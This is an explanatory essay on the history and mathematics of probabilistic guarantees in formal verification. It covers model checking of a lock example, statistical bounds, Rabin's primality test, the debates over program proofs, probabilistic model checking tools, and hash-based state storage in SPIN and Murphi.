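# How formal methods came to accept probabilistic guarantees, and what that means for safety claims about advanced AI

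## What is a probabilistic guarantee, and how does it differ from a proof?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing computer systems and reasoning about what they can do. Engineers apply them to circuits, communication protocols and flight software, where ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. They were originally used for formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a model of a system meets a specification. The model is a simplified mathematical description of the system, and the specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. A successful proof gives an exact guarantee, which holds for every behaviour of the model. A probabilistic guarantee allows for error and states the maximum probability either that the system fails or that the check itself is wrong.

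### A proof about a lock

Suppose two processes (running programs) share a printer that only one may use at a time. Könighofer (2023) models the kind of lock that prevents them from using it at once in *Temporal Logic + CTL Model Checking*, a set of lecture slides from Graz University of Technology. Each process is idle, waiting for the lock or holding it, and a shared flag shows whether the lock is free. An idle process can start to wait. A waiting process that finds the lock free takes it and sets the flag to taken. A process that holds the lock releases it and sets the flag back to free. The processes take steps one at a time, in any order.

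The specification is that the two processes are never inside together. To check it, a program starts from the state in which both are idle and follows every possible step. One step leads to two new states, a second step to three more and a third step to the last two. The system can therefore reach eight of the 18 combinations that one could write down, and none of the eight has both processes inside. The specification therefore holds for any order of steps, however long the system runs.

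This procedure is model checking, the automatic verification of a model by examining all its reachable states. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) trace it to work that they and a colleague did in the early 1980s. Until then, verification mostly meant writing proofs by hand, and a short program could need a long proof. When a specification fails, a model checker returns a counterexample that engineers can replay and study. For example, Könighofer's slides include the requirement that a waiting process eventually gets in. The lock violates it, because one process can wait while the other enters, leaves and queues again in an endless loop. The model checker returns this loop as the counterexample. If a fair coin decided who moved next, the loop would go on forever with probability zero. An exact check would still count it as a failure, because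 it tests only whether a behaviour is possible.

The trouble is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of processes, which researchers call state explosion. With *n* processes sharing the lock, either no process is inside and each is idle or waiting (2ⁿ states), or one is inside and each of the others is idle or waiting (*n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ states). Two processes give 8 states, 20 give about 11.5 million and 40 give about 23 trillion. Clarke and colleagues put the comfortable range for plain enumeration at around a million states, which this toy lock exceeds at 17 processes. Compact representations and simplified models have raised the limit far higher for many systems, but in the worst case the explosion appears to be unavoidable.

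Even a complete check covers only the model. In Könighofer's version, a process tests the flag and takes the lock in a single indivisible action. On a machine that splits the action in two, both processes can read "free" before either writes "taken". Both then go in and the printer jams, even though the proof is still valid. Sifakis said in an interview with *Communications of the ACM* that for software running on hardware "we don't know how to construct faithful mathematical models". Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, ranks a wrong formal description of the system or its requirements first among the ways a formal verification can mislead, followed by gaps in what the analysis covers and then bugs in the proof tool.

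### Four claims that carry a number

People attach probabilities to the safety of a system in at least four ways, and the resulting claims can look similar. They differ in where the randomness comes from and who controls it. The table states each claim for the lock. A "contested entry" is when one process enters while another is waiting, and a "collision" is when two processes are inside at the same time.

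| Claim | As stated for the lock | Source of the randomness | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed failure probability | "1 in 20,000 contested entries ends in a collision" | The system: unreliable memory and the order of steps | The designers, in part; the modeller supplies the figures |
| Error probability of the check | "The chance that this check skipped a state is at most 4 in a million" | Coin tosses inside the checker | Whoever runs the check |
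| Bound inferred from a sample | "At most 1 in 1,000 contested entries ends in a collision, with 95% confidence" | The situations that the trials happen to contain | The testers during the trials, the environment afterwards |
| Degree of belief | "I am 95% sure that this lock will never fail" | The assessor's ignorance | Nobody, though the assessor can look for more evidence |

For the computed probability, suppose the flag is stored in a faulty memory cell that loses one write in 10,000. Both processes are waiting. One enters, but the cell loses its write, so the flag still shows the lock as free. If each process is equally likely to move next, there is a 1/2 probability that the second enters before the first leaves. The chance of a collision is therefore 1/10,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 20,000. Probabilistic model checking automates such calculations for models with known transition probabilities.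 It uses Markov chains and related mathematics, which the next section covers. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) cites an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used models with more than ten billion states.

The result involves no sampling, but it is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. The 1/2 is especially doubtful, because operating systems do not choose the next process at random. An analyst can instead assume that an opponent chooses the order of steps, which doubles the probability to 1 in 10,000. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe models that combine chance with free choices in this way, so that a tool can compute the worst case over every possible schedule or every move by an attacker.

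A check can also have an error probability of its own. If a checker lacks room to store all 11.5 million full states of a lock with sound memory and 20 processes, it can instead store a short fingerprint of each state, such as a 64-bit number, using a fingerprinting rule that it picks at random. If two states share a fingerprint, the checker treats the later one as already visited and skips it, and may therefore miss a collision between processes that lies beyond it. There are about 6.7 × 10¹³ pairs of states and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible fingerprints, so the chance that any pair shares a fingerprint is at most about 4 in a million. This is an upper bound on the omission probability, the chance that the checker skips at least one reachable state.

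The randomness is in the checker, not the lock, which either permits a collision or does not. Any collision the checker reports is real, so only a clean result can be wrong. A second run with a new, randomly chosen fingerprinting rule cuts the chance that both runs miss the same error to less than 1 in 70 billion. Repetition helps only against errors that come from the random choice of rule. An ordinary bug in the checker will produce the same wrong answer on every run.

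The third claim starts from observation. Software does not wear out, and a bug that causes a failure will cause it again whenever the same circumstances return. Rushby (2013) explains in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* that failure is still a matter of chance because a system meets a changing stream of situations, some fraction of which set off the bug. Even a program that contains no randomness can therefore have a failure probability. That probability depends on both the program and its operational profile, the distribution of situations it meets in real use. If the same lock moves to a busier machine, its failure probability changes even though its code does not. An exact guarantee, by contrast, does not depend on how often each situation arises.

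### What a clean record can show

Suppose that testers run the lock through 3,000 contested entries and see no collision. Let *p* be the unknown probability of a collision in one contested entry. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The largest *p* that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time satisfies

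(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. The approximation is close even at 20 trials, where it gives 15% and the exact calculation gives 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

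The 95% is a confidence level, which describes how often a statistical procedure gives a correct statement when people repeat it. If many teams each tested a system and computed a bound by a sound method, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true failure probability. Any single team's bound is either right or wrong, and the 95% describes the method that produced it.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, examined tools for statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from simulated runs of a model, and found that many are wrong more often than their stated confidence level allows. One cause is the textbook Wald interval, whose width depends on the variation in the sample. After 50 runs without a failure, the sample has no variation, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero. If the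 true failure probability is 1 in 100, all 50 runs will be free of failures about 60% of the time, so the supposedly 95% interval misses the true value at least 60% of the time.

The formula applies to real use only if the trials are representative and independent. Trials are representative if conditions arise in them as often as in real use, and independent if they do not influence one another. If the testers run the lock on a quiet machine, where the dangerous timing almost never arises, they will learn little about a busy machine, whether they collect 3,000 clean entries or 3 million. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, raises the same problem for machine learning, where sampling methods rest on assumptions about the distribution of inputs that may fail in practice.

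### Belief about a lock that never changes

Statisticians distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is an assessor's lack of knowledge about the world. Both apply here. Rushby illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Even someone who knows the bias cannot predict the next toss, and that uncertainty is aleatory. Uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, and more tosses reduce it.

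A degree of belief that the lock is correct is epistemic, meaning that it reflects what the assessor knows. The code is fixed, and whether it will ever fail in its intended use is already settled, so evidence changes only the assessor's belief. An assessor might give equal odds to two possibilities, that the lock never fails or that it fails in 1 of every 1,000 contested entries. A failing lock would survive 3,000 entries about 5% of the time. After a clean record of that length, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, raises the assessor's belief in a flawless lock from 50% to about 95%. A colleague who began at 10% would reach only 69% after seeing the same trials, although both would compute the same 3/*n* bound.

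Critics of degrees of belief usually object to this dependence on the starting opinion, or prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the probability of events that have not yet happened, defends degrees of belief by arguing that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, so assessors do better to state what they know and include it in the prior. The paper also warns that a 95% bound chosen out of caution may lead to poor decisions later. A manager who treats 1 in 1,000 as the lock's actual failure rate will replace the lock with one known to fail once in 2,000 entries, although the clean record is just as compatible with a lock that never fails.

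Being 95% confident that a lock has no flaws doesn't mean expecting it to fail 5% of the time, because a flawed lock might fail every day or once in a century. Rushby and the statistician Bev Littlewood worked on a way to get from that confidence to a failure rate through the "probability of perfection", discussed in its own section below.

### Four degrees of acceptance

A field can "accept" probabilistic guarantees in several senses. The weakest is that researchers publish them as legitimate work. Probabilistic model checking has long been accepted in this sense, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorted about 400 publications on its applications alone.

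Use in industry is a stronger sign, because companies spend money on the method and act on its results. But they can do so without any outside body taking notice. According to Rushby, aircraft makers test their complete systems on a massive scale, but don't count that testing as evidence when they show that the software is safe enough.

A standard permits a probabilistic claim when it lists such a claim as one acceptable way to meet a requirement. Rushby quotes a 1988 advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration under which numerical probabilities "may be used" as "aids to engineering judgment". An applicant may therefore offer a number, but the official who reads it still judges whether the requirement is met.

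A regulator relies on a probabilistic claim when it approves a system partly because of the claimed probability and would otherwise need other evidence from the applicant. Among Rushby's examples, software that shuts down nuclear reactors comes closest to this kind of reliance. Its assurance has traditionally been based on random tests that reproduce real operating conditions. Rushby says it is very expensive to show with such tests that the software fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the emergencies in which it is needed.

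## Why did researchers who proved programs correct let probability in?

In the 1970s and 1980s, critics used probability to question whether a proof could make anyone certain about a program, and the researchers who wrote such proofs fought back. From the mid-1980s, researchers in the field began to prove theorems about programs that make random choices. This use of probability was much easier for them to accept, because the probability was part of what they had to prove and the proof itself stayed exact.

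### A test with an error that the user can set

In 1976 the computer scientist Michael Rabin presented a way to test whether a large number is prime by making random choices. *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (Rabin, 1980) gave the full version. Exact methods took far too long on large numbers, unless the numbers had a special form or the user assumed the extended Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved.

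To test a number *n*, the program picks a smaller number *b* at random and makes two checks. The first is whether *b*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, as it must if *n* is prime. For the second, the program keeps halving the exponent while it stays whole, raises *b* to each new exponent, subtracts 1 and looks for a factor shared with *n*, other than 1 and *n* itself. If *b* fails either check, *n* is certainly composite (not prime), and Rabin calls *b* a witness. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 2 is a witness. Dividing 3⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 1, so 3 passes the first check. But 3⁴⁵ leaves 27, and 26 shares the factor 13 with 91, so 3 is also a witness. Of the 90 candidates, 18 pass both checks, including 9.

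Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three-quarters of the candidates are witnesses. The chance that *k* independent random picks include no witness is therefore at most 1 in 4ᵏ. With 30 picks, that is less than one in a billion billion, which Rabin said "seems small when compared to the frequency of machine errors".

This comparison is the core of the case for tolerating error. Anyone who rejects the test because it might be wrong has to run an exact method on the same fallible hardware, usually for longer. Rabin gave no measured rate of machine errors, but one is hardly necessary, since a sceptic who thinks computers are more reliable than Rabin did can add ten picks and cut the bound by another factor of a million. Beame still teaches this point in *Randomized Algorithms*, a set of university slides, saying that an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is "practically just as good as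 0" because a hardware fault is more likely. In practice, people mostly went on using the faster random test even after Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found an exact test that runs in polynomial time in 2002.

The bound also holds for each number separately, whatever mix of numbers people choose to test, because all the randomness comes from the tester's own picks. But anyone who can predict those picks can search for a composite number that passes every one of them. Rabin cautioned that a pass "is no proof" that *n* is prime. It does not make *n* prime with probability 1 − 1/4ᵏ either, because the bound, like a confidence level, describes the procedure.

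### Are proofs themselves only probably right?

Rabin's test soon appeared in a much broader attack. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it, generalised it and used the result, not by checking a chain of formal steps. Even then they can be wrong. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group had published contradictory results about the same topological object, exchanged proofs, and found no mistake in either.

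On this account, proofs of programs never go through that process, because they are long, shallow and dull, and nobody will read them. In a 1977 conference version of the paper, De Millo and colleagues told of a researcher who built a fast search routine, with a proof of correctness, into a text editor at Berkeley. A systems programmer who didn't understand the routine replaced it with a much slower one. The 1979 paper added that real software changes constantly, and that a proof for one version may not carry over to a version that differs by a single line.

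De Millo and colleagues used probability to support this argument. If any very long proof is at best probably correct, they asked on behalf of those they called "probabilists", why not state theorems with probabilities and give probabilistic proofs? Their example was Rabin's test. They called this view of truth "closely allied to the engineering notion of reliability" and urged computer scientists to aim for reliable rather than perfect programs, as bridge builders aim for reliable bridges.

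In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already accused the conference version of confusing Rabin's "probable", a mathematical notion, with its own "believable", which depends on human fallibility. On probability, this objection seems decisive. Rabin's bound follows from a theorem and from random choices that the tester makes. No theorem gives the chance that a referee overlooks an error, and a second referee does not divide that chance by four, because a step that misleads one reader may well mislead the next. Leslie Lamport, another pioneer of program proofs, replied to the paper in 1979 with *Letter to the Editor*. In a note on that letter, he complained that the paper offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he admitted that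 there were "quite a few" of those.

Some of the paper's predictions failed. De Millo and colleagues thought fully automatic verification was out of the question, but within a few years model checkers were doing it for finite-state designs. A machine-checked proof also doesn't need human readers, though people still have to trust the checker. Their worry about specifications has held up better. They pointed out that somebody has to turn an informal wish into a formal requirement, and that no formal proof can cover that step.

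### The program and the machine

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, raised a different objection to proofs of program correctness. He accepted that one can prove things about algorithms, because they are logical structures, but argued that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and that only experience can show how physical things behave. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, held the view Fetzer was disputing. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Hoare as holding that one can in principle find out all the consequences of executing a program from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning".

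Ten verification researchers protested in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said it attacked a parody, since nobody in the field promised certainty about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had promised it in print, and that he objected to pursuing verification in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

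Others accepted that there was a gap between the mathematical model and the physical machine, but disagreed about its size. As Barwise recounts, Bevier, Smith and Young described program verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions, and thought the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical model was too small to matter. Dobson and Randell said that a proof is evidence that a program is correct because it rules out certain kinds of error, and that the field had oversold such proofs. Barwise, a logician, thought the defenders had conceded too much, since all applied mathematics depends on how well a model fits the world, and models of computers fit better than most because people built the machines and know how they work.

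If verification makes predictions about machines, its conclusions about them are somewhat uncertain even when the proof is flawless. Nobody in this exchange worked out how uncertain. Rabin could compare two error rates because the user controlled one of them, but users have no similar control over the chance that a model misdescribes a machine.

Practitioners dealt with the gap by testing as well as proving. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) describes asking a colleague what remained to test in seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions. The colleague's list included code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it doesn't cover, timing, and whether the programming interface is the one people wanted. Testers had also found bugs in the unverified parts of the CompCert compiler. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's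 argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether.

### Programs that toss coins

Meanwhile, designers were deliberately building chance into systems. Suppose two identical devices transmit at the same moment and garble each other's messages. If both follow the same fixed rule and wait equally long before trying again, they will collide forever. Ethernet avoids this by making each device wait a random time. The two could still draw the same delay every time, so no proof can show that every run succeeds. But one can prove that a message gets through with probability 1, or within a given time with probability 0.99. Anyone who wanted to verify such a protocol had to reason about probability or reject a design that works.

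Kwiatkowska and colleagues trace the field's first algorithms for computing the probability that a program meets its specification to the 1980s. Moshe Vardi, and then Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis, developed them for specifications written in temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events. They mainly wanted to prove that randomised algorithms were correct, which had been difficult to do by hand, especially when several processes ran at once.

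The simplest model for the job is a Markov chain, a set of states in which each step has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state. The lock with the faulty memory cell makes a small one:

- In the state *contested*, one process is about to enter while the other waits. With probability 0.0001 the cell loses the write and the chain moves to *exposed*. With probability 0.001 the day's printing ends and it moves to *closed*. Otherwise the entry goes well and the next contested entry begins.
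- In *exposed*, a process is inside but the flag shows the lock as free. Half the time the second process enters and the chain moves to *collision*. Half the time the first process leaves, and the chain returns to *contested*.

Let *x* be the probability of ever reaching *collision* from *contested*, and *y* the same probability from *exposed*. From *closed* it is 0, and from *collision* it is 1. Each unknown is the average of the values one step later:

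*x* = 0.0001 *y* + 0.001 × 0 + 0.9989 *x*

*y* = ½ × 1 + ½ *x*

The first equation gives 0.0011 *x* = 0.0001 *y*, so *x* = *y*/11. Putting that into the second gives *y* = 11/21 and *x* = 1/21. With about 1,000 contested entries on an average day, the processes collide on roughly one day in 21.

In 1994 Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published a logic for stating such requirements, which is now called PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). The requirement that the chance of a collision be at most 5% reads

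P≤0.05 [ F collision ]

where F means "eventually". It is true in *contested*, because 1/21 is about 4.8%. PCTL can also set a deadline in steps. A later logic, CSL (continuous stochastic logic), does the same for systems in which events occur at random moments in continuous time, so that an engineer can require, for instance, that a server take more than a second to respond with probability at most 0.02.

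For people used to exact proofs, this was a small concession. They gave up only the requirement that every run be good, and they could still use algebra to determine whether the formula was true or false. The result, as before, depends on the figures that go into the model. If the memory cell loses one write in 5,000, the answer nearly doubles and the formula is false. Fetzer's gap between model and machine remains, and the error rate is one more place where the two can differ.

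### The worst case over choices

A Markov decision process removes the doubtful assumption of a fair coin. Some of its states allow several actions. Each action has its own probabilities for the next state, but the model assigns no probability to the choice of action. A policy is a rule that settles every choice.

In the lock, the scheduler chooses which process moves in *exposed*. If the second process always goes first, *y* = 1 and *x* = 1/11, or about 9%. If the first always leaves in time, *x* = 0. A model checker computes both extremes, and a PCTL formula counts as true only if it holds under every policy, so the 5% requirement now fails. The 1/11 is an average over the memory cell's faults and a worst case over the scheduler's choices.

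This keeps much of the old exact guarantee. The engineer needs probabilities only for events with a stable frequency, and can leave anything that an opponent controls or nobody understands as a free choice. Simulation (covered in a later section) handles such models badly because a random run isn't well defined until something settles the choices, according to PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* manual page.

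PRISM, developed by Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and others, became one of the main tools for this work. It stores large models compactly when they have a regular structure. *A STORM is Coming* (2017) introduced Storm, a rival tool from RWTH Aachen University in Germany. Its developers built it in modules so that researchers could try out new algorithms. At launch, Storm lacked several of PRISM's features, including simulation and games between players. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) teaches Storm through Python, focusing on Markov decision processes.

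### Solvers that stopped too early

Real models can have millions of equations, and solving them by elimination is often too slow. The standard shortcut, value iteration, starts by setting every unknown to 0, puts those values into the right-hand sides to get new ones, and repeats. The values climb towards the true answer. For decades tools stopped when two successive rounds differed by less than a small tolerance.

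For the lock, *x* is 0 and *y* is 0.5 after one round. After two, *x* is 0.00005 and *y* is still 0.5. If the tolerance is 0.0001, the program stops here and reports a collision risk of 1 in 20,000, when the true risk is 1 in 21. The values change slowly because most steps lead back to *contested*, so a small change doesn't mean they are close to the true values. A tolerance of one in a million gives a much better result, but it is still off by nearly 0.001, almost a thousand times the tolerance. Since the values approach the true values from below, the error makes the system look safer than it is.

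*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls it surprising that, until about a decade earlier, popular model checkers had no sound rule for when to stop iterating. Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege found a solution, and Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues found one independently. Interval iteration runs a second sequence downwards from 1 and stops only when the two sequences are close together. After two rounds on the lock, the lower value of *x* is 0.00005 and the upper value is 0.998, so the wide gap shows that the calculation isn't finished. Decision processes need an extra step, because a policy that can circle forever among the same states can keep the upper value at 1. The program merges such states before it starts. Christel Baier and colleagues extended the method to expected costs and rewards.

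But computers round their arithmetic, and *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) showed that ordinary rounding can make even interval iteration return incorrect results. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) returned to the field's original method and proved an implementation of the algorithm correct, rounding included, then built it into mcsta, an existing model checker.

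Unlike Rabin's, these errors came from the structure of the model, so a second run would repeat them, and nobody could bound them. Researchers who had accepted probabilities in their specifications treated an unbounded error in the solver as a defect and worked to remove it.

### From coin-tossing protocols to learned models

Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorted about 400 papers that applied the method once tools were available. Early work stayed close to the original purpose, analysing randomised algorithms for tasks such as electing a leader among identical processes. In 2005 Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan conjectured which starting positions made one such algorithm slowest and supported the conjecture by model checking, but a proof took more than ten years. Researchers next applied the method to communication protocols, then to security and biology. In biology, they modelled the chemistry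 of cells rather than systems people had designed.

In these studies the probabilities increasingly came from outside the program. Analysts compared two airbag designs against safety standards, and researchers from the engineering company ABB used Markov chains to estimate the reliability of an industrial control system with more than 100 components. A study of a fault-tolerant circuit design exposed a flaw in an earlier analysis. More recently, researchers have focused less on checking a finished design and more on computing a good policy for a robot or an underwater vehicle. Some models are now built from data, such as records of how diabetes patients use insulin pumps or of passes in professional football.

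An algorithm's designer chooses the probability of a coin toss inside it, but a probability estimated from data may be wrong. One response is to give each transition a range of probabilities, and Storm supports decision processes of this kind. If an engineer knew only that the lock's memory cell loses between one write in 20,000 and one in 5,000, and the coin was still fair, the chance of a collision on a given day would lie between 1 in 41 and 1 in 11.

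## Why did chip designers accept checks that might miss an error?

When a finished chip turns out to have a design error, the maker usually has to fix the design and manufacture the chip again, which takes months and can cost millions of dollars. Yet from 1980 researchers developed checks that could miss an error, and engineers used some of them on commercial designs. The chance of a miss comes from the checking program, which makes random choices to save time or memory.

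### Comparing circuits at random points

Engineers rewrite circuits many times to make them smaller or faster. After each change, they have to confirm that the new version computes the same function as the old one, which is called equivalence checking. A circuit with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, has about 10³⁰ input combinations, and two versions may differ on just one of them, which random testing would almost certainly miss.

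*Equivalence of Free Boolean Graphs can be Decided Probabilistically in Polynomial Time* (Blum, Chandra and Wegman, 1980) gave a way round this for one class of diagrams. The method turns each function into a polynomial and then tries numbers other than 0 and 1. AND becomes multiplication, and NOT *x* becomes 1 − *x*. OR becomes addition if its two sides can never be true together. "Exactly one of *a* and *b*" becomes *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*. For inputs of 0 and 1 this gives the same answers as the circuit, but a program can also evaluate it at *a* = 7 and *b* = 20. The program works in a finite field, which here means dividing every result by a fixed prime *p* and keeping the remainder. With *p* = 101 the result is 50. "At least one of *a* and *b*", which becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, gives 89, so the two functions are different.

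Each function has only one such polynomial in which no variable is squared, so equal functions always give equal values. Different functions can still give equal values at some points. Suppose two circuits with 100 inputs differ only when every input is 1. The difference between their polynomials is then the product of all 100 variables, possibly with a minus sign. In a field, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so the polynomials agree only where at least one variable is zero. If the program draws each value at random from a field of about 2³¹ elements, the chance that at least one of the 100 is zero is at most 100/2³¹, or about 5 in 100 million.

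The same bound, *n*/*p* for *n* inputs, holds for every other pair of different functions. Their difference can be written as *A* + *Bx*, where *x* is one of the variables and *A* and *B* contain only the others. If the random values make *B* nonzero, exactly one value of *x* makes the difference zero, and the program picks that value with probability 1/*p*. By the same argument with one variable fewer, the random values make *B* zero with probability at most (*n* − 1)/*p*. The two probabilities add up to at most *n*/*p*. (If *B* is zero everywhere, the difference is just *A*, and the smaller bound applies.) A second run with new random values cuts the bound for 100 inputs to about 2 in 10¹⁵.

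*Formal Verification using Probabilistic Techniques*, by Krenz and Dubrova, describes how researchers applied a probabilistic method to circuits in the early 1990s. The program reduces each of two circuits to one number, its hash code, and compares the codes. Different codes prove that the circuits differ, which Krenz and Dubrova thought made the method especially attractive to people hunting for bugs. If the codes match, the circuits may still differ, but the user can set the chance of that error, as in Rabin's primality test.

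The difficulty is getting the polynomial. A program can't simply replace each gate with arithmetic when one signal reaches the gate by two routes, because *x* AND *x* is *x* in logic, but 7 × 7 is not 7. The diagrams of Blum and colleagues avoid this problem because no path through them tests the same variable twice. Shen, Devadas and Ghosh (1993), in *Probabilistic construction and manipulation of Free Boolean Diagrams*, worked out how to build such diagrams from ordinary logic circuits.

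Krenz and Dubrova instead started from a list of conditions, no two of which can be true at once. Given such a list, their random method was faster than binary decision diagrams, the leading exact method. But these lists can be very long. In one benchmark, the list grew from 206 conditions to 12,307. The random method took 0.70 seconds on the long list, while the exact method took 0.28 seconds on the short one. Most of the successful equivalence checkers at the time used the exact diagrams. On this evidence, the length of the lists limited the random method more than its tiny chance of error did.

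### One bit for each state

Model checkers had the worse problem of running out of memory. A typical state description took about 100 bytes, so a computer with 64 megabytes could hold only a few hundred thousand states. In 1987 Gerard Holzmann of Bell Laboratories introduced a drastic way to save space, which he called bitstate hashing or supertrace.

The checker keeps a long row of bits, all set to 0 at the start. When it reaches a state, it uses a hash function, a formula that scrambles the state's description, to calculate a position in the row. If the bit there is 0, the checker sets it to 1 and explores the state. If the bit is already 1, the checker skips the state, even if it set that bit for a different state. Holzmann's tool, SPIN, makes this mistake less likely by calculating two positions for each state and skipping the state only if both bits are 1.

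Holzmann offered bitstate hashing only as a partial search. *An analysis of bitstate hashing* (Holzmann, 1996) explains that designers rarely know how many states a model has until they have finished searching it. When the states don't fit in memory, no method can guarantee covering them all. Disks were too slow, because at a hundredth of a second per lookup, ten million states would take more than a day. Holzmann assumed that even an approximate answer is valuable to a designer in that situation, so he tried to reach as large a share of the states as possible.

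In *Reliable Hashing without Collision Detection* (1993), Wolper and Leroy objected that an error can lie in the last 1% of the states. They wanted to know the probability of missing even one state. To store a million states with a 1 in 1,000 chance of confusing any two of them, a table of single bits would need about 10¹⁵ bits. They instead calculated each state's position in an imaginary table with 2⁶⁴ entries and stored that position, a 64-bit number, in an ordinary table. This takes eight bytes per state.

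They tried it on a communication protocol with 427,567 states. Storing the full descriptions took 73 megabytes. Bitstate hashing used 33.8 megabytes and missed 121 states, while the compressed version used 3.6 megabytes and missed none. Holzmann replied that this compared one method at its best with the other at a poor setting, and measured both with equal amounts of memory:

| Memory (megabytes) | States reached by bitstate hashing | States reached with 64-bit compression |
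|---|---|---|
| 4.19 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 2.09 | 99.9% | 61.3% |
| 0.52 | 98.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.26 | 85.7% | 7.7% |

With too little memory, the compressed table fills up, while Holzmann's bitstate hashing loses states gradually, which makes it clearly better for finding bugs in a model too large to search completely. But 98.5% coverage is not a 98.5% chance of catching an error, since the missing states may all lie behind one that the checker wrongly skipped. Holzmann acknowledged that the effect of such a mistake depends on the design. If many routes lead to each state, the checker will probably reach it another way, and repeated runs with new hash functions will cover states that earlier runs missed. But repeated runs help much less if all the states lie along a single path, because one early mistake cuts off the rest.

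### Five bytes and a bound

*Improved Probabilistic Verification by Hash Compaction* (Stern and Dill, 1995) cut the storage to five bytes per state and still bounded the omission probability. Wolper and Leroy had counted any two states with the same compressed value as a mix-up. Five bytes allow about 1.1 trillion values, and 80 million states make up 3.2 × 10¹⁵ pairs, so almost 3,000 pairs would share a value.

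Stern and Dill calculated a state's place in the table independently of its compressed value. The checker looks in that place, moves on if it finds a different value there, and stops at the first empty slot. It therefore compares a new state with only a few entries, and it never compares most states that share a value, because they sit in different parts of the table. Filling a table of 80 million slots completely takes about 1.3 billion comparisons, each with a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of a false match, so the chance of at least one false match is about 0.12%.

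Stern and Dill put the omission probability below 0.13%. A second run with new, independent functions lowers it to less than 1.7 in a million. They advised users to store a few more bits instead where possible, because each extra bit halves the probability without another run.

They built the method into Murφ (also written Murphi), a model checker from their group at Stanford, and tested it on three examples. One was a textbook lock for two or more processes, and the other two were industrial cache coherence protocols, which keep processors from working with outdated copies of shared data. The examples had between 1.2 million and 6.7 million states, and the checker omitted none of them. One example took 3,232 seconds with the method and 3,187 without it.

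A test in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence for a bound of 0.13%, so Stern and Dill also deliberately made the method fail. They shrank one protocol to 109,080 states, stored far too few bits, and ran the checker 100 times at each setting, choosing new hash functions each time. The share of runs that omitted states matched the predictions. At a setting where 55% of runs omitted at least one state, the average number omitted was only 3.2.

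The protocol belonged to the Scalable Coherent Interface, or SCI, an industry standard for connecting processors. In *Automatic Verification of the SCI Cache Coherence Protocol*, Stern and Dill found several errors in the code that defines the protocol. The checker found every error in the smallest configuration, with two processors and one memory address, after examining a few thousand states. The largest model they could check had three processors and 5.8 million states. Since real machines could have many more processors, Stern and Dill said they regarded formal verification "only as a debugging tool".

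Engineers have to shrink a large system and leave parts of it out before a model checker can handle it. Stern and Dill judged that these simplifications were more likely to hide an error than the hash functions were, so a small omission probability didn't trouble them.

### A bound that holds for every design

Rabin's argument persuaded chip designers. The tool makes the random choices itself, so the bound on the chance of a missed error holds for every design, and an engineer who finds 0.13% too high can lower it by using a little more memory. In *Enhanced Probabilistic Verification with 3Spin and 3Murphi*, Dillinger and Manolios repeated Rabin's comparison with hardware. They estimated that with 64 bits per state, the chance of omitting even one state was around one in trillions, and they thought a random hardware error was more likely to make the checker miss something.

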